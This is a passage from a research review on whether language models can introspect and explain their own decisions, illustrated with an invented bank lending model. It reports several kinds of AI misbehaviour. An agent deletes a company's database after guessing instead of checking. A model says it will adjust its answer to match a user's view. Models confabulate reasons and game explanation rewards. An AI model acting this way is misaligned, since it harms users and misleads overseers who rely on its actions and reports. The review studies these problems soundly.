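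The advantage Mayne and colleagues found, one extra correct guess in a hundred, is compatible with the small traces of model-specific information in Blandfort and Pawar's data. Together, the experiments suggest that models without special training have a slight advantage over outsiders on the specific case they are handling. There is no good evidence that they have one when describing their general tendencies.

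### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers also disagree about what a model would have to do to count as introspecting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan require only that the model accurately report an internal state and that the state help cause the report. They applied this definition to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini described how it had written a poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and the description was probably an imitation of human writers. The other report was about Gemini's sampling temperature, and they accepted it as a minimal case of introspection.

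Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model has two possible next words and gives one of them probability *p* at the standard temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

For the invented applicant, the bank's model has a 70% probability of answering "Reject" at temperature 1. The probability rises to about 84% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 60% at temperature 2. An accurate self-forecast therefore depends on a setting that the bank can change at any time and that doesn't appear in the prompt. The officer should tell the model the temperature before asking how often it would answer "Reject".

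Gemini could sometimes work out whether its sampling temperature was low or high from the text it had just written. The setting affected the text, which affected the report, so the setting and the report were causally linked. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that treating such a link as enough for introspection sets the bar too low. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you are asleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can correctly report that you have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

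They then tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge the temperature setting used to generate a sentence. In the first study, each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In the second study, models judged the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. They did no better than chance, and were no better at judging their own sentences than those of other models.

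This is good evidence that the models inferred their temperature from style, but weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies it after the model has computed its scores for the next word, so the setting leaves no trace inside the model until a word has been drawn. A model could in principle detect that it keeps writing words it had given low scores, but ordinary training would not reward it for doing so. By contrast, at least some of the reasons for a loan decision must affect the model's activations before it answers.

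Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, raises a philosophical objection to Comșa and Shanahan's definition. When people introspect, they can't be mistaken about whose mental state they are reporting. If you notice a pain this way, you don't have to ask who is in pain. A model that judges its temperature from a piece of text can make that mistake, because the text could have come from another model. A model that explains a decision by rereading it can make the same mistake. In Wu's experiment, some models defended choices they hadn't made.

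Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. They would also require the model to represent its own states as states, such as representing that it had guessed an answer. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Accurate reports alone can't establish that a model represents its states in this way, because a simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain value got too high could also be accurate.

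The bank doesn't need to settle the philosophical question. Comșa and Shanahan's definition suits an officer who wants to know whether an explanation has any connection with the decision. Song and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging whether the model is worth consulting instead of an outsider.

### Learning about oneself from the record

People learn a lot about themselves without privileged access. Someone may learn from old messages that they are always late, and their friends may have known it for years. Some philosophers believe we learn even about our own minds by interpreting ourselves as we interpret others. If they are right, it would be odd to conclude that nobody understands themselves.

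If a bank gave its model a log of the model's past decisions, the model might correctly report that it rejects most applicants who earn under £25,000. On a prediction-based account, the model would understand that tendency if it could also apply the pattern to new cases. A bank officer with the same log would understand the tendency just as well, but the model would still understand it.

Current models don't seem especially good at predicting their own behaviour from a record of it either. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, models that had read part of their own record predicted the rest with a correlation of +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached +0.28. The bank should therefore have another model read the log too, and check both models' forecasts against new decisions.

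A log is less helpful for the claim about this decision. It may show that income usually matters, but not that it mattered for this applicant. The model might have rejected them for a missed payment. The model could test this by running edited versions of the application, as the officer would. If it answers "Why?" immediately and without tools, it can rely only on general knowledge and the text of the conversation, which an outsider also has, or on some privileged access to what happened.

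Privileged access matters most when nobody can rerun the case. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's staff wanted to know why. The agent confessed that it had guessed instead of verifying. The staff could have given a different model the same logs and the same question. If that model had given the same answer, they would have learned nothing from the agent's confession that an outsider couldn't have inferred.

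## Checking inside the model where a report comes from

Unlike the staff at PocketOS, researchers with access to a model's weights and activations can examine how it produced a report, to find out whether the process that led to the decision also led to the explanation. If it did, the report is grounded, meaning that the model would have given a different explanation if it had reached the decision differently. A model that cites low income for every rejection will often be right, but its reports aren't grounded.

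### Comparing the stated method with the computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 6, and worked out how some features affect others. They found that the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

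When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of adding.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the trace shows no carrying. Changing the numbers wouldn't have exposed this, because both methods give 94 for 36 + 58. Even a wrong answer of 85 to the original sum could come from either a forgotten carry or a poor estimate. A model could therefore answer every what-if question about its sums correctly and still be wrong about how it does them.

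Tracing can also support what a model has written. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning went through the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Researchers can also test whether a step matters by changing it. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

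Finding a step is better evidence than failing to find one, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. In 2025 it also took a few hours of human work to understand the trace of a prompt with tens of words, and a loan application with a covering letter would be a much longer prompt.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can avoid much of this work by putting a known state into the model themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called concept injection:

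1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The difference, *v*, represents bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations.
3. Add *v* to the activations *h* at one layer (one stage of the model's computation), with a strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

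A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects a fifth of the injections and never raises a false alarm. There was certainly an injection if the model says "yes", but there is still a 44% chance of one (0.4 / 0.9) if it says "no". In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the injection had affected its words even though the model didn't report it.

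### Influence without detection

The successes might have a similar explanation. If researchers strengthen a model's tendency to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without detecting anything about its own state. Lindsey raises this objection himself, so he asks the model whether there was an injection at all.

An intervention can change a model's internal state and also lead to an accurate report that doesn't depend on that state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this general problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). Tang, Kim and colleagues found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) that ordinary training on self-reports leads to it. Morris and Plunkett think concept injection is the only experiment that effectively rules it out. In concept injection,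 researchers add a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations. This gives the model an obvious reason to write about bread, but no obvious reason to write that someone has tampered with it.

An injection could still make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such shift when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect of injection. Those models showed the same shift when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

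Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At many layers, a model that had received an injection was as likely to report that another model had received one as to report its own. At one of the better settings, Qwen3-235B still reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains, but a raw detection rate overstates it.

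A model injected with the concept of bread might say "yes", it detects an injected concept, because that lets it go on to talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a stricter prompt that penalised any mention of a concept, and two open models still detected some injections without false alarms.

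In most of these experiments, the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, so a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to rely on results stored from that part. The model detected 0.3% of injections, but 39.9% after the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's middle layers contained signs of the injection even when it denied one. A model's denial may therefore reflect how it has learned to talk about itself rather than a lack of information.

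The best evidence against a simple bias towards "yes" comes from inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies features in Gemma 3 27B that promote "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, which suppress the ones promoting "No". When the researchers reset the "No" features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. When the researchers copied the suppressed levels into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one in up to 25% of trials.

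Researchers don't yet agree on which parts of a model do this detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single attention head (a part that brings in information from earlier words) mattered much. But *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced detection to a small circuit of individual attention heads, and the circuit recurs in three families of models.

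A model can detect an injection without knowing what was injected. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". Giving the model the right word beforehand improved its naming of concepts more than its detection of injections, which suggests that the two abilities are separate. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, because the model registers that something is unusual and then makes up what it was. If the bank's model worked this way, it could correctly report that something odd had affected its decision but misidentify what it was.

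### Asking whether the model meant it

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what the loan officer wants to know. He had Claude read a sentence and answer with the first word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into its activations before the replaced answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a word unrelated to "bread" had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the answer didn't have the same effect.

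The model's report of its intention therefore depended partly on earlier activations, not just on the text, something the choice-blindness experiments could not show. But the report was false even though it was grounded in an internal state, because Lindsey had planted that state.

Even if a bank's model can detect an injected state representing bankruptcy, it may not know whether that state made it reject an applicant. To test whether it knows, researchers could inject the state while the model decides and remove it before the model explains its decision. They should use some applications where the injection changes the decision and others where it doesn't. A model that knows its reasons should cite bankruptcy more often when the injection changed the decision.

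### Reading activations for the cause

Instead of planting a state, researchers can read the activations and look for a cause that the model's explanation leaves out. Three tools translate activations into words:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
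- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help predict the results of their CHIVE experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour, for example that renaming two parameters would correct Gemma's mistake about random numbers. It then repeated the estimate with up to five uses of one tool. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. The tools didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings also didn't help.

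Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped, for instance by revealing an association the target had memorised, but misled Opus in other cases. Karvonen and colleagues found that the output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

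The same difficulty would arise with the loan officer. Any model that reads an application will probably represent the applicant's income, so finding that representation in the activations just before "Reject" doesn't show that income caused the rejection.

The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word was easy to spot because it showed up in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary decision is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or circuits. Or the information may be there, but researchers may need better tools or better ways of using them to find it.

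Some researchers recommend using these tools to suggest explanations rather than to test them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation, and found that Opus could guess each one from a description of the behaviour alone.

In this test, Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The failure therefore doesn't count against methods that change activations, such as replacing Texas with California.

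### Whether the decision and the report share a cause

Suppose the bank model originally cited low income as its reason for rejecting the invented application, and researchers can suppress its representation of income. They run the application many times with the representation intact and many times with it suppressed, and ask for a reason after each rejection.

| Do rejections become rarer? | Does the model stop citing income? | What this suggests |
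|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Income affected both the decision and the explanation |
| Yes | No | The explanation was right, but the model would have given it anyway |
| No | Yes | The explanation depended on income, but the decision may not have |
| No | No | The model cites income whether or not it represents it |

Even the result in the top row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have used the income once to decide and again, separately, to write a sensible explanation. A different model explaining the same rejection would also stop citing income if its representation of income were suppressed. It would be more informative to suppress something that general knowledge can't supply, such as how heavily this particular model weighs income against time in a job.

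Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied weights of this kind in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, including price and noise. The training examples showed only the choices. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives correlations.

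| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inferred from choices and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights inferred from choices and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. Atkinson and colleagues used this gap to create 32 pairs of models that made good choices for a new character. One model in each pair accurately reported the weights behind its choices, and the other didn't. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

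In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were in the same layer, the 38th. In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered most for choosing were 11 layers later. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover the same share of the effect, the accurate models needed between a twelfth and an eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones.

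This is the most direct evidence so far that a decision and a report can come from the same source inside a model, and the method doesn't require anyone to read the report. But it separates groups of models better than individual ones, because the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 for accurate models and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 0.2 would miss about 30% of the accurate models and wrongly accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from what drives its choices. They studied simple preferences in small sets of added weights, while a bank's model is likely to weigh applicants in more complicated ways.

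### From one report to a tendency

Internal evidence is most useful for checking a specific statement about a specific case. It can show that a step the model described took place, or that changing an internal state changes both the decision and the explanation. It can't explain why this run ended in "Reject" rather than approval, because the random draw determined the outcome.

A statement such as "I reject most people who earn under £25,000" is about many applications, and the model may reject one low earner because of income and another because of a missed payment. A trace of either decision wouldn't show how often the model rejects low earners overall. Even Atkinson and colleagues had to infer the models' weights from their choices before they could tell which reports were accurate.

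A model's description of its tendency may also be correct but have no connection with the computation behind any decision. Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risk and warned, in a passage Morris and Plunkett quote, that the habit and the description of it could be separate effects of the same training. Suppose the bank trains its model to favour applicants with steady jobs, and the model also learns to describe itself as valuing steady work. The description would be true, but later training could change the habit without changing the description.

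Tracing more explanations strengthens the evidence, but slowly. If the bank traced ten randomly chosen explanations and found all of them grounded, up to 26% of the model's explanations could still be ungrounded (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to trace 59 explanations and find all of them grounded.

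## How training models to explain themselves changes the evidence

Tracing dozens of explanations is slow, so a bank might prefer to train its model to explain itself correctly. The bank could take 10,000 old applications, edit one fact in each, record whether the model's decision changed, and fine-tune the model to answer questions about such edits. Researchers have tried several versions of this, and the trained models usually do much better on the tests they were trained for. The better scores are harder to interpret, because training also changes the model that the answers are about.

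Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the explanations it learns may become outdated. Blandfort and Pawar call this a "fixed-point problem", and their tuned models partly described how they had behaved before tuning. For example, if a model rejects an invented applicant but would approve the same applicant with a higher income, it learns to answer "yes" when asked whether a higher income would change its decision. That answer becomes wrong if the model drifts during training and starts to approve the applicant at either income. Collecting new examples helps only until the next round of training changes the behaviour again.

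### Old lessons and current behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version of itself a trained model describes. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and exam questions with a planted cue, such as "Hint: A":

1. The original model answers each question with the cue and without it.
2. The researchers turn each pair of answers into an explanation, for example that removing the hint would change the answer to B.
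3. They fine-tune the model on these explanations, which never change, and penalise it for moving away from its original answers.
4. They run the trained model on new questions, with and without the cue, to see how it behaves now.
5. They compare its explanations with its current behaviour and with the original model's behaviour.

Training tries to minimise

(error on the explanations) + λ × (divergence of the current answers from the original ones)

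where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat. On new questions, 88% of the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour and 78.5% matched its original behaviour, although every training example had described the original. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one rather than the original 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged whether the narrator of a Reddit story had behaved badly, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request from a particular kind of user.

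Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The model's behaviour also drifted much further, with about 54% of answer pairs still matching the original model's late in training on the exam questions, compared with 86% with the penalty. A bank that fine-tunes a model on explanations alone could therefore end up with explanations that describe how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

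The tuned model's behaviour might simply have become easier to describe. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the tuned model's behaviour and explanations. The copy was right about the tuned model 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the tuned model itself. This gap also weakens the argument that models predict themselves well only because they resemble themselves. The copy started from the same weights and had been trained on the tuned model's answers, so a more similar outside model would be hard to find.

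The researchers then looked inside the model with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired prompts that had the same hint but led to different answers and explanations. At each position they measured how far the patch moved the model's score for an answer or explanation:

(score after the patch − score in the receiving run) / (score in the source run − score in the receiving run)

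A patch's effect is scored 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the source run. Across positions, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the untrained model. So the penalised training seems to have made explanations depend on some of the same activations as answers. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which the explanation also has to state, because patches moved that answer and the explanation together in only one direction.

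Nobody fully understands when this happens. When the researchers replaced some training explanations at random, the effect survived as long as at least 70% of them fitted the model's current behaviour, and disappeared at 60%. Yet training Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour also produced the effect, although these agreed with explanations of Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of questions. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The fine-tuning method also matters. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources, but its smaller versions did not produce the effect.

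If the effect appears, it can extend to behaviour the explanations never covered. In one experiment, the researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense science questions, without any explanations for them. The model then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions. This partly answers the worry that a habit could change while the model's description of it stays the same. However, the two kinds of training happened at the same time, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the bank fine-tuned its model again a year later.

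The loan officer can run the same comparison on 500 test applications. Suppose the trained model and the original behave alike on 450 of them. Only the other 50 are evidence of which model the explanations describe. If the explanations fit the trained model in 35 of those and the original in 15, that is good evidence that the trained model isn't just repeating what it was taught to say. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance if the explanations were equally likely to fit either model.

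### Gains that stay with the cue

Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue. A bank needs explanations that are also accurate when nobody planted the cause.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. A predictor reads the reasoning and guesses what the model would answer to a changed version of the question. If the guess is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, for instance to say that a professor's supposed opinion influenced its answer. Training then favours reasoning that leads to correct guesses.

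With planted cues, the predictor's score rose by about 35 points. This score combines the share of influenced answers that the predictor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

√(share caught × share cleared)

A predictor that correctly labels half of the answers influenced by the cue and 98% of the others scores √(0.5 × 0.98), or 0.70. A predictor that labels every answer as influenced scores 0, because it gets all the uninfluenced answers wrong.

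The gain was only about 2 points when a language model wrote the changed questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. This figure is plain accuracy, so it isn't on the same scale as the earlier gain, but the contrast is still large. There was no gain on general exam questions. On two other sets of questions, the predictor improved similarly when it saw only the model's answers, so the model had become more predictable without explaining itself better. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on planted cues and training on the more varied questions.

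Even a small change to the cue could make the training much less effective. One large Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues that warned against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A bank that trained its model to admit when a manager's approval swayed it might therefore learn little about when a manager's objections did.

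In one of their examples, a user admits to eating a donut that their husband was saving, asks whether this was a big deal, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" because the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would say "yes", but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It then answered "no". The new explanation predicts the model's behaviour much better than the old one. But written reasoning can influence the answer, so training may have changed how the model decides as well as how it reports its decisions. The new reasoning could accurately describe how the trained model decides without revealing why the original model answered "no".

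There is some evidence that training a model to give one form of explanation also improves its explanations in another form. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed words from short texts one at a time to find the word that most affected a model's judgement, then trained the model to name it. The trained models also got better at editing a text to change their own judgement. But part of this skill may be general knowledge about language, since any reader would pick "hate" as the most important word in "I hate waking up early".

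### Better predictions without better reasons

Karvonen and colleagues had much more varied training material, because their CHIVE system finds the causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. They used this material to train two versions each of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. One version of each model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. The other learned to write out the causes, using reports from the same investigations.

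The yes-or-no training improved both models on new investigations, on conversations from a different source, and on planted cues, which they had not trained on. On the new investigations, they were about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. This is better generalisation than Hase and Potts found, and good evidence that a model can learn to predict the effects of many kinds of edit.

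The written explanations improved much less. The table shows how often each version attributed its answer to a planted cue when the cue had changed the answer and when it had not. The cue was the user's opinion about a quarrel in the first setting and a suggested exam answer in the second.

| Trained version | Opinion: cue mattered | Opinion: cue didn't matter | Exam: cue mattered | Exam: cue didn't matter |
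|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes-or-no | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, written explanations | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes-or-no | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, written explanations | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

The contrast is clearest in the small model. After yes-or-no training, it usually answered correctly when asked whether the user's opinion had mattered. After training on explanations, it named the opinion as a cause about equally often whether or not it had mattered, so its explanations couldn't be used to distinguish the two cases. The large model's results are more mixed. Its explanations were right in 68% of cases, up from 59% before training, while its yes-or-no answers were right in about 64%. It answered "yes" too rarely, although its probabilities distinguished cases where the opinion had mattered from those where it hadn't better than its answers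 did.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to predictors, which had to guess the effects of edits in new investigations. The untrained models' explanations didn't help, while the trained models' helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which did better with the conversation alone. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations usually help, but their models were mostly classifying structured records, where there are fewer possible causes.

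The form of the training examples may have made the problem worse. They were first-person reports that listed causes and measured results, for example that the model gets the range right about 97% of the time when parameter names are neutral. A model that has learned to write this way can make equally specific claims about a new case that nobody has tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models' claims were confident, specific and often wrong. A loan officer would probably find such claims more convincing than a vague explanation.

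Explaining is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, because the question already names the possible cause. The tests may also understate what the models learned. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones. But the same system had produced both the training examples and the test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

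*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found single models that predicted well but explained badly. The table doesn't show this because it compares separately trained versions. The researchers inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and trained models to say whether the insertion had changed their answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between its replies and the real effects rose from about 0 to 0.54. But when asked to explain its answer, the same model rarely mentioned the words it had learned to detect and often gave a generic explanation instead.

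The next method tried was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. This raised the correlation between mentions and effects to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Stating the right reason therefore seems to need its own training, at least in small models.

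This result has the problem that Guo and colleagues studied. The rewards depended on labels recording which words had changed the original model's answers, and these labels were not updated as the model changed. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, which would make outdated explanations true.

### The dispute about privileged access

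In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to make choices using particular preferences and found that they could report how heavily they weighed each attribute. Further training on accurate reports improved this ability, and the improvement carried over to other decisions, including some that the models had not learned through fine-tuning. These results support claims about what drives a model's choices, but showing privileged access would also require comparing the model with a trained outsider.

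Two studies made this comparison with the same pair of models and reached opposite results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict what Qwen would do if a hint were removed from an exam question. Qwen's predictions were completely right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama's were completely right 58.1% of the time after training. Qwen also did better than Llama, by 64.0% to 54.1%, at predicting what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations.

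Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models on 23,944 CHIVE claims about Qwen, and again on the same number about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. They offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none for hints either. Alternatively, more varied questions may need more training, because a model must learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any inside information.

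The tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require, which may matter. Li and colleagues required the model to give Qwen's new answer, such as "B". A tuned copy of Qwen can probably work out the answer Qwen would give without the hint, much as it would in a normal run, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. CHIVE asks whether an edit would change how often something happens in long replies, which is hard to work out in a single silent run. This would fit the earlier evidence that models know more about single responses than about rates. But the form of the answer doesn't explain everything, because Qwen still led Llama by 87.0 to 70.5 when Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change.

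Their results also leave room for the view that the advantage comes from similarity. In another task, models described what various internal features of Llama 3.1 8B represent. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but Llama 3.1 8B's close relative, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, so the two Llama models shared the advantage over Qwen.

Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, so the trained model was not quite explaining itself. This could be an advantage for a bank, which could use the original to make decisions and the copy to explain them, so that training the copy wouldn't change the decisions. But the copy would then be explaining a different model, and its accuracy wouldn't show that the original understood anything.

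Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep a single model's behaviour fixed by adding a penalty like Guo and colleagues' to the yes-or-no training. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. They suggest this is what we should expect if the model was relying on facts from training rather than inside information.

More research may not settle the dispute quickly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models generalise across several kinds of question about themselves, but it did not establish what information they used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits the privileged access hypothesis to models "under appropriate elicitation", so defenders can answer any negative result by saying that the researchers didn't ask or train the model in the right way. A fairer standard is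 to credit a model with an advantage only if it shows one on the kind of question the judge cares about.

### When a test becomes the target

All these methods train models on tests close to those earlier researchers used to judge explanations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general danger, known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training can raise a score without improving the quality that the score used to indicate.

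Measures that training doesn't directly reward can fail too. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on 16 kinds of legal task with a reward based on surface features of its answers. Accuracy fell on every task, and on nine it fell to zero. A separate score, designed to detect over-reliance on surface features, ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, almost every answer scored close to 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the score no longer distinguished between answers. It failed because it used some of the same features as the reward. The paper concludes that a diagnostic score has to be independent of what the training rewards.

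Simulatability could fail in a similar way. If the bank rewards its model whenever a colleague predicts its decisions correctly, the model can earn the reward by explaining its decisions better or by making simpler ones. A model that rejected everyone with an income under £25,000 would be very easy to predict once it explained that rule, but it might be a worse lender. Li and colleagues suggest training behaviour to match explanations, which could make sense if the explanation describes a better policy than the one the model follows. The match would then come from the training, and wouldn't show that the model had understood its old behaviour.

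Cheah and colleagues looked for two kinds of cheating. The model might copy large parts of the question into its explanation, which would make it more likely to mention the right word, but they found no significant increase in copying. It might also give shorter explanations, which would be less likely to mention a word that didn't matter. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word. The reward depends on a single word, so the model isn't rewarded for including anything else that affected the answer. A bank that rewarded only correct mentions of income could end up with explanations that are accurate about income but omit the missed payment.

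Training can also remove much of a check's value as evidence. In the earlier invented example, passing the hard check raised the probability that a report drew on real causes from 50% to 89%. Suppose the bank trains its model on that check, and the pass rates rise to 95% for reports that draw on real causes and 70% for confabulations. A pass now raises the probability only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

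The model's score has gone up, but a good score is now much weaker evidence. Training may also have increased the share of reports that name real causes, which would raise the starting figure of 50%, but the officer can't find out whether it did from the check the model trained on.

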